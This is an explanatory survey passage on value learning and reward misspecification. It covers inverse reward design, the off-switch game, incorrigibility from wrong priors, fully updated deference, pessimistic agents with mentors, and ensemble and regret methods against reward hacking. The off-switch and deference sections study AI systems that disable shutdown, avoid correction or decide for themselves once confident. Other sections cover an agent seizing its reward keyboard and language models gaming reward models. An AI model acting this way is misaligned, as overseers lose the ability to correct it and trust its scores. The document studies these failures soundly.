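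Suppose Alice's environment has two routes of equal length, one entirely over dirt and one across ten tiles of grass, and her weights send the robot over the dirt. The robot initially assigns equal probability to a grass tile being worth −0.2 or +0.2, and to a lava tile being worth −5 or +5. Dirt is worth 0. If grass is worth −0.2, the grass route is worth −2, and with κ = 1 Alice chooses the dirt route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. If grass is worth +0.2, she chooses it with probability 12 per cent. Her choice therefore raises the robot's probability that grass is worth −0.2 from 50 to 88 per cent.

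Her choice has no effect on the probabilities for lava, which she didn't consider. Neither route crosses any lava, so the lava count is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero in both the exponential and Z, and the robot still considers −5 and +5 equally likely. It has become more confident about grass, which Alice did consider.

Computing Z exactly is usually impossible, because each term requires working out how a robot with different weights would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it. One of their approximations treats Alice's objective as though she had demonstrated the resulting routes herself.

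### Why the robot avoids the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated grids. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. They compared how often a robot using their method entered a lava cell with how often a robot that optimised the written objective literally did.

In the simplest version, the robot could identify each terrain directly. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, the robot that treated the objective as evidence entered the lava less often.

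A harder version removed the lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and Alice's score came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. Inverse reward design still worked about as well. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could easily label a lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to reason from routes planned over the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made the true weights harder to infer.

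Uncertainty about the value of lava is not enough to make a robot avoid it. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 from the robot's score, a direct route takes ten steps and crosses one lava tile, and a detour around the lava takes fourteen. If the two possible values of lava average to zero, the direct route has an expected value of −1 and the detour −1.4. A robot that maximises expected value therefore drives through the lava, as it would if it had never considered lava's value. The researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

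The robots in the experiment avoided lava because they planned for the worst case. They sampled plausible weights and judged each route by the least favourable ones. In the example, the direct route then scores −6 and the detour still scores −1.4. But the same rule would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar tile even if it were a pot of gold.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a different constant to each candidate objective's scores doesn't affect a robot that maximises the average, but it can change which candidate looks worst. If the designers set one action's value to zero under every candidate, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless another is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring scores against typical behaviour in the training environment.

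### Assistance games

Alice's objective is a single message, but people usually keep reacting to what a machine does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person observes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. Both players gain when the person teaches the robot about θ and the robot learns, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

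A kitchen robot might not know whether its owner cares more about speed or about keeping the worktop clear. It can learn something about this by watching the owner cook dinner as usual. An owner who wants to teach the robot might instead put away each jar with exaggerated care, which is slower but shows that a clear worktop matters more.

If the robot assumes the owner is teaching when she is only cooking, it may read a message into a jar she happened to leave out. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that takes a teacher's actions literally does better than a robot that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. This favours the literal reading when designers are unsure whether the person will be teaching.

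### When an AI gains by leaving its off switch alone

An AI with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether it goes ahead.

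Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who judges correctly with probability p, a good action goes ahead with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. The value of deferring is

0.6 × 10p − 0.4 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 4

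| Probability that the person judges correctly | Value of deferring | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.7 | 3 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 2 | Defer or act |
| 0.5 | 1 | Act |

When the person judges perfectly, deferring is worth three times as much as acting, because the person blocks every bad action. This is an example of the paper's main theorem, which says that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

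Deferring beats acting only if p exceeds 0.6, the robot's probability that the action is good. The same rule holds for any such probability g of at least one half. Acting is worth 10(2g − 1) and deferring is worth 10(g + p − 1), so deferring is better exactly when p is greater than g. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will defer only to someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

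Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes refuse to defer to people. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault.

But the same reasoning applies to adults in the scoring gap. The rater in the dam example misjudged whether the spillway gates would open, and the car owner couldn't tell a good gearbox diagnosis from a bad one. On questions like these p is low, so an AI built on this principle has the least reason to defer where human judgement is weakest. The people concerned should want the AI not to defer if its estimates are sound, but if they are unsound, those people have lost their means of correcting the AI.

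The paper also treats people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Let U be the value of the action, with a normal distribution of mean μ and variance σ², and let h(U) be the probability that the person allows it. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is then

Δ = σ² · E[h′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope h′(U) measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is therefore large when the robot is very unsure and the person's choices closely follow what is good for them. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes, in a different model, that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person is not fully rational.

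Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety makes it less useful, because a robot that ignores what it knows about people cannot work out which action to propose. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

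### Values and mistakes can produce the same behaviour

To learn from what people do, an AI needs some idea of the mistakes they make. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner. The planner includes every bias and lapse of memory, and it turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

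A woman who pays for a gym every month and never goes may want to be fit but be bad at following through. Or she may just like having a membership, in which case she is behaving rationally. Asking her might help in practice, but her answer is also behaviour, and an observer who doesn't know how honest or self-aware she is can explain it in more than one way.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. This holds even if the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person more would not solve the problem.

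Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with such ambiguity, makes things worse here. A realistic account of a person needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that people want to do exactly what they do needs only a description of their behaviour. An account that reverses both the sign of the reward and the planner, so that the person seeks the worst result by an inverted standard, predicts the same actions and is barely longer. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether people want something or its opposite.

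Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Designers could build some of these assumptions into an AI. Inverse reward design already includes one such assumption, that Alice is reasonably competent in the environment she had in mind.

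This answer is convincing for obvious slips, but less so where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which such judgements differed between cultures, and in which a person's view of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Somebody would have to decide which judgements the AI should adopt, because it could not determine this from the behaviour it observes.

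### What happens if the prior is wrong

The prior an AI starts with also has to give the truth some probability. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which it doesn't. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate +54 when the true value is −50.

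The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it is uncertain only between 2 and 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5 per cent of games this costs 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because by the robot's calculation carrying on is always better than stopping.

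Carey then lets the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which brings the average to 0.9. But the faulty robot avoids the states in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the command leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

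A broader prior would have prevented the original failure. Suppose the robot had allowed a 10 per cent chance that its formula contained the sign error. If the formula were correct, people would order the safe action only by mistake, so the order would be strong evidence of a fault. If people err less than 1 per cent of the time, as Carey assumes, the robot's estimated probability of a fault would rise from 10 to more than 90 per cent, and the robot would obey.

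However, designers would have to anticipate each kind of error in this way, and Carey points out that reasoning about every possible world and set of values would take too much computation. People want an off switch most when the designers have overlooked something. Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the system has no incentive to remove, and considers this quite feasible.

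### An AI that has learned all it can

If the prior is good enough for the AI to keep learning, the AI becomes less uncertain and so has less reason to defer. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's research group by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation associated with Yudkowsky.

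In the off-switch game, deferring to a person who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time is worth 5. Suppose the robot can study the person's emails, purchases and conversations until its own verdict on the action is right 95 per cent of the time. Following that verdict is worth 10 × 0.95 − 4 = 5.5. The robot can work this out before it begins, so it does better to disable the switch today, study the person and decide for itself later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this case out, because it assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the objective.

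A defender of assistance games can reply that these values are the person's own, so if 5.5 is correct, the person is better off with a robot that decides for itself. This is a problem only if the robot is wrong about its accuracy. If its verdict were really no better than a coin toss, following it would be worth 1, and the person would have been much better off keeping the switch.

This reply is correct but doesn't answer the main objection. The robot estimates its accuracy using the same prior that may be wrong, so it has no independent way to notice the error. Uncertainty therefore cannot be relied on to make an AI accept correction when its designers have specified the learning process badly, as some researchers had hoped. It can still make an AI cautious while the AI knows less than the people it works for, and how useful that is depends on how long that period lasts.

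### Building in what is known about human values

Stuart Armstrong accepts that maximising a single proxy is dangerous, but suggests that designers often leave out things they know. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he imagines an agent with 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables. People certainly care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Spending has diminishing returns, so spending 200 units on one variable raises it from 0 to about 14. Some variables are "stiff" and need 40 times the spending for the same result.

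The agent's behaviour depends on how much of this knowledge its objective contains. The following figures assume 40 stiff variables and returns that follow a square root, which fits Armstrong's example:

| Objective | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown variable | Each stiff variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
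| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Under the first objective, the agent neglects everything the designers failed to name. Under the second, it spreads its resources more widely but still leaves the stiff variables close to zero, although people almost certainly care about at least one of them. The third adds the belief that human value is fragile, meaning that a future can be terrible because it lacks a single important thing, so the agent looks after every variable.

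Unlike the worst-case planner in the lava experiments, Armstrong's agent maximises an average over everything it considers possible. The minimum represents a claim about what people value, and a softer version would let the agent make more trade-offs.

Demski disagrees in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argues that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives is just another slightly wrong objective, which may also fail under strong optimisation. The agent might find an outcome that does very well by most of the candidates and terribly by the true one. Without further assumptions, the true objective needs more than half the weight to ensure that it has any influence. The guarantees of Bayesian learning also usually require the true objective to be among the candidates.

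In the discussion below the post, Armstrong answers that the claim about half the weight holds only if value grows roughly in proportion to resources. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people want gardens and a 40 per cent chance that they want libraries. If value is proportional to spending, the agent does best by spending everything on gardens. If value grows with the square root of spending, the best split is 69 per cent for gardens and 31 per cent for libraries, and if people turn out to want libraries, they still get 55 per cent of the best possible result.

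Diminishing returns therefore protect values that the agent considers unlikely, but only if they are on its list. Armstrong asks what an agent should do without such a list, or with a variable that people might want either high or low. He and Demski agree that this kind of information reduces the damage from Goodhart's law, but neither is sure that it can eliminate the damage.

### Choosing what to ask

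An uncertain AI can also ask people what they want. Since their time is limited, it should choose the questions that will teach it most. The standard measure is the expected fall in entropy, where entropy is the amount of uncertainty in bits:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Alice's robot assigns equal probability to lava being good or bad, which is one bit of uncertainty. It assigns an 88 per cent probability to grass being bad, which leaves about 0.53 bits. If Alice answers reliably, the robot will therefore learn almost twice as much by asking about lava as by asking about grass.

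*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. The robot then has misleading evidence about distance to people, and a standard learner uses its first questions to correct for it. Merker and colleagues sort the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter. The most informative questions are then about the features the person neglected.

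In simulation, this method recovered the person's preferences better than the standard one, by 13.0 per cent on average after five questions and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. Merker and colleagues also tested it with 12 people, each answering ten questions per task. Performance improved further when the robot told them which feature it was unsure about, though some participants disliked this because they wanted to weigh all the features together. In the simulations, such explanations sometimes helped at first but then reduced performance, because the answers did not show how to balance the neglected feature against the others.

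*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) finds that an AI that can only watch people learns more from their hard decisions than from their easy ones. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, so those decisions reveal nothing about how a doctor weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. A doctor who treats patients once the probability of a heart attack reaches 20 per cent reveals that she considers missing one four times as bad as treating unnecessarily.

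To estimate that threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, an observer needs at most about

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If borderline patients are ten times rarer, the number is 738. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

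The method also works for some imperfect decision makers, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. This is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's result because Laidlaw and Russell assume that people prefer correct decisions to incorrect ones, which rules out the reversed values that make the general problem unsolvable. They also assume that the observer knows the true probability in each case.

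Good questions and hard cases reveal preferences that people have but haven't stated. They help less with the dam, where the rater would sincerely give the wrong answer about the gates. Merker and colleagues' method also starts from a list of features that might matter, so a robot whose list doesn't include lava, or anything that stands in for it, cannot ask about lava.

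## Assume the worst where scores are uncertain

A robot that has no information about lava can't ask about it, but it can treat anything it doesn't recognise as dangerous. An outcome should get a high score only if it does well under every plausible interpretation of the evidence. If some interpretations make it excellent and others make it terrible, the terrible ones count for more. This approach, called pessimism, tries only to make sure that any mistake in a score is an underestimate, whereas the previous two approaches try to fill in the missing score correctly.

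*Learning to be cautious* gives a simple example in which an agent looks at handwritten digits and presses one of eleven buttons. Ten buttons stand for the digits, and pressing the right one earns 1 point. The eleventh always earns 0.25 points. When the agent is shown a picture of a shoe, a classifier trained only on digits may still be confident that it is a 7. A pessimistic agent presses the eleventh button and takes the guaranteed 0.25.

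### An agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) turned this idea into an idealised agent with provable guarantees. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and reward that would follow any series of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns.

To choose a plan, the agent takes the most probable models in order until together they hold more than a share α of the probability. Call this set M. The agent then picks the plan whose worst result within M is best:

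best plan = argmax over π of ( min over ν in M of V_ν(π) )

Here V_ν(π) is the reward that model ν predicts for plan π, with later rewards counting for less. A higher α admits less probable models and so makes the agent more pessimistic.

Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In another, it depends only on which keys somebody presses, so the agent could earn the maximum by seizing the keyboard. Both models fit everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose it assigns them these probabilities:

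| Plan | Reward depends on the keys (70%) | Reward depends on satisfaction (30%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seize the keyboard | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average seizes the keyboard. With α = 0.95, the set contains both models and the agent does its job. With α = 0.5, the set contains only the first model, so the agent seizes the keyboard.

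A pessimistic agent avoids experiments, so it could easily learn nothing. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

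In the long run, this agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and imagine a "trap" model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. If the agent initially gives the trap model a probability of w_E, then with a probability of at least

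1 − (1 − α) / w_E

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Only the mentor can do that.

The proof works because the trap model and the true model make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can favour one over the other. If α is high enough to keep the trap model in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

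The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise E, not a description of it. The mentor doesn't have to recognise E. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to spot a dangerous series of actions that they would never carry out themselves. The guarantee therefore covers outcomes that nobody can judge, provided the mentor wouldn't cause them, whereas an off switch works only if someone notices the danger.

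But E can be any event, including a good one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also leave unprecedented benefits, such as the first cure for a disease, to its mentor. The required level of pessimism can also be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires α to be 0.99999999, and the agent then has to plan around a great many far-fetched models. Watching the mentor for a long time first would help, because it raises the probability of the true model and, with it, that of the trap model.

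The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But in a forum post about the paper, Cohen questions how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust, and calls it "definitely not tractable".

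*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, outlines a more practical version. Training pushes a second network to learn a world-model that predicts low rewards but still fits the data almost as well as the best model available. The agent learns to act inside this pessimistic model. Suppose the data contain many lies, and people punished them all. The most likely explanation is that people punish the lies they notice, but the data also fit a world in which every lie is punished, so the agent learns to avoid even lies that nobody would catch.

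If the second network can find a plausible disaster behind every action, the agent can do nothing. Cohen suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and using ordinary averages for the rest. This would make the agent more useful, but designers would have to name the harms they are worried about, which the original theorem did not require.

### A formula for pessimistic scores

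Developers of language models need a measure of uncertainty they can compute for every reply. A common choice is an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. When the models' scores for a reply differ, its value is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues ask which single number should replace the usual score in those cases.

Let p be the distribution of possible scores for a reply. With an ensemble, each member's score has equal probability. Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q to make the reply look bad, but who pays for moving away from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

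r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The same steps as in Gans's derivation of the optimised model lead to the solution

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary multiplies the probability of each score by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight towards the low scores. Taking logarithms gives log(Q/p) = −r/β − log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. When this goes back into the total, the two terms in r cancel and leave

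r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Developers had already been using three simpler rules, and Hahami and colleagues show how each one relates to this formula. When β is very large, any change costs the adversary too much, Q stays equal to p, and r̃ is the mean score. When β approaches zero, changes cost almost nothing. The adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, so r̃ is the minimum. Between these extremes, the formula expands into a series:

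r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. Stopping after the second term gives the third rule, the mean minus a penalty for variance. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution and an approximation otherwise.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version that uses Bayesian reasoning to average over the uncertainty, with no adversary. It reverses both minus signs, giving +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], so that uncertainty raises the score. Designers have to judge for themselves whether an overrated reply does more harm than an underrated one. Choosing the pessimistic version means deciding that it does, which is reasonable when a search for high scores will find the overrated replies.

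### Ten reward models and one doubtful reply

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply +1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.5, the formula gives

−0.5 × log(0.8 × e⁻² + 0.2 × e²) = −0.5 × log(1.586) = −0.23

so two dissenting models are enough to turn a good score into a slightly bad one. Other values of β give:

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Pessimistic score | Mean minus variance penalty |
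|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | Falls without limit |

The variance penalty works well when β is large. At β = 0.1, it gives the reply a score of −2.6, although none of the ten models scored the reply below −1. A developer using this rule would rank the reply below one that all ten models scored at −2.

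Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a single unusually low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But a small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71 per cent of the true value.

The formula also needs scores whose spread reflects real uncertainty. In standard training, a rater who barely prefers one reply gives the same label as one who is almost certain, so the model never learns how sure the raters were. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the raters' confidence.

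Under these conditions, pessimism could correct the mistake in Gans's three-answer example, where the overrated answer C beat A by 0.64 to 0.62. If all members of an ensemble gave A the same score but their scores for C had a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance penalty at β = 0.1 would lower C's score by 0.05, and A would win.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is

Unfamiliarity, like disagreement, can be a sign of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures how unfamiliar an answer is by adapting a method called curiosity, which encourages a learning agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. The paper turns this reward into a penalty and calls the result caution.

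As a reward model reads an answer, it produces long lists of numbers inside its network before it arrives at a score. Yu and colleagues train a smaller network to predict one of these lists, using only a language model's ordinary answers. The smaller network predicts well for answers like those and badly for strange ones. The pessimistic score is then

r̂(answer) − λ · (prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs example questions but no human ratings.

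The experiments used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest score. Yu and colleagues increased N from 1 to 512 and counted correct answers. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BBH-Hard, which goes beyond mathematics. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at 512, in per cent:

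| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the best result. On the other two sets, the system did better when it returned the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model relied on superficial signs of quality when the problems were much harder than those it was trained on. A penalty can reduce the influence of such scores but can't make them informative.

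In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, carefully numbered but wrong answer first among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry. The answer also left out the required marker before the final number. With the penalty applied, it fell to 996th place. On a question about a pet shop, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th place to first.

The predictor works best when it is only moderately accurate. Larger versions matched the reward model's internal numbers more closely but led to fewer correct answers, because they also predicted the strange answers well. The target matters too. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 answers never rose above 74.9 per cent at any penalty strength.

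Choosing the most familiar answer works well only where familiar answers are usually right, as they were on GSM8K but not on the two harder sets. If the typical answer to a question were a common mistake, being cautious in this way would mean favouring the mistake. This approach would also be less useful for a question like the one about the dam, where a familiar-sounding report can contain an error that raters regularly miss.

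### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turning each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary replies. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot replies.

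This variety helped in choosing summaries. With the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues tried several ways of picking the best of many summaries and compared each pick with the starting model's own summary. A larger reward model scored the pick higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 per cent when five models that shared their initial training chose it, and 90 per cent when five models trained separately from the beginning chose it.

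All members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the human comparisons for the chatbot, about 8 per cent of replies contained a list, and raters chose those replies no more often than they rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's replies contained a list. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. A system trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

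Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls among familiar outputs, but can agree on outputs far from the training data because they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes the system towards these unfamiliar outputs. If all ten models in the earlier example had wrongly scored the reply +1, the mean, the minimum and the entropic formula would have returned 1, whatever the value of β.

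*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose developers train n reward models independently using the same process and optimise a language model against their average score. As n grows, the optimised model's true value approaches what it would be if the developers had used the process's long-run average score. The bound on the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. Averaging removes the problem if the long-run average equals r*, but it does not remove a consistent bias in the training process.

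In Gans's example, the preference data favored the spurious feature, so every reward model trained on those data would probably learn to reward it. A larger ensemble would only make C's score of 0.64 more precise.

Developers could try to detect this by measuring how often pairs of models make the same mistake, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges each accept half of all bad answers, and no single judge's verdict helps predict another's. If the three verdicts are fully independent, all three judges accept one bad answer in eight. But with the same pairwise figures, they could also all accept one in four, or none.

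Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is avoids part of the problem, because an answer can be unfamiliar even when every model scores it highly. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that track distance from the rated examples. But 8 per cent of the rated replies contained a list, so a reply with a list isn't unfamiliar. The proportion of replies with lists changed, and a penalty applied to one reply at a time may well miss that.

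### Regret instead of the worst case

Pessimism can also make results worse. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score across an ensemble generally worked less well than taking the mean or using the other rules they tried. Hahami and colleagues attribute such results to small or correlated ensembles, where taking the minimum discards all but one model's score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on stored data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from new outputs.

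The usual approach, distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the policy with the highest value in its worst plausible scenario. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) think the trouble is that this approach judges the worst case by value. They propose minimising worst-case regret instead, where regret is how far a policy's value in a scenario falls below that of the best policy for that scenario.

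Suppose answer A has a score of 1 and answer B has a score of 0.5, and that the true values could differ from these scores by a total of 1 point. The system has to decide how often to give each answer:

| Probability of giving A | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Always giving A earns nothing if A is really worth 0. An even split has the best worst-case value, since it never averages less than 0.25. But it ignores that A scored twice as high as B. If A is really worth 2, an even split earns 1.25, which is 0.75 less than always giving A. Giving A three quarters of the time has the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice.

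Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of answers. Let δ be the total error they allow for. Each answer below the top one then receives a probability of

max(0, r̂ − t) / δ

and the top answer receives the rest. The threshold t falls as δ grows, so more answers get a share. In the example, δ is 1 and t is 0.25, which gives B its 25 per cent.

They tested the idea on a small language model, using one reward model for training and a separate, stronger one in place of human judgement. The figures are the largest improvements over the starting model according to the stronger judge, averaged over five runs:

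| Training method | Largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO (standard method) | 1.27 |
| PPO (standard method) | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Optimising the worst-case value and both ensembles did much worse than using no protection. This is good evidence that pessimism can do more harm than it prevents. The evidence for the regret method is weaker, because only its full version beat the standard methods. That version increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point, on the assumption that the score becomes less reliable there.

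Wang and colleagues chose the initial δ by comparing the training score with the stronger judge on a sample of replies. For outcomes in the scoring gap, developers have no such judge, so they would have to guess how wrong the score might be. If they guess too low, the method relies too much on the score, and if they guess too high, it misses useful improvements.

The regret method also relies on the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues prove that it achieves at least as much true value as the worst-case method if the score ranks every answer correctly, even when the sizes of the scores are wrong. The ranking is wrong in Gans's example. Suppose the designers happen to set δ to exactly 0.64, the sum of the errors for A, B and C. The worst-case method then gives each answer a third of the time, while the regret method gives A 39.6 per cent of the time, B 17.7 per cent and C 42.7 per cent.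 Both have an average true value of 0.633, compared with 0.743 for the starting model. They do worse because neither takes into account that the starting model gives C only once in fifty draws.

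## Optimise less and stay close to familiar behaviour

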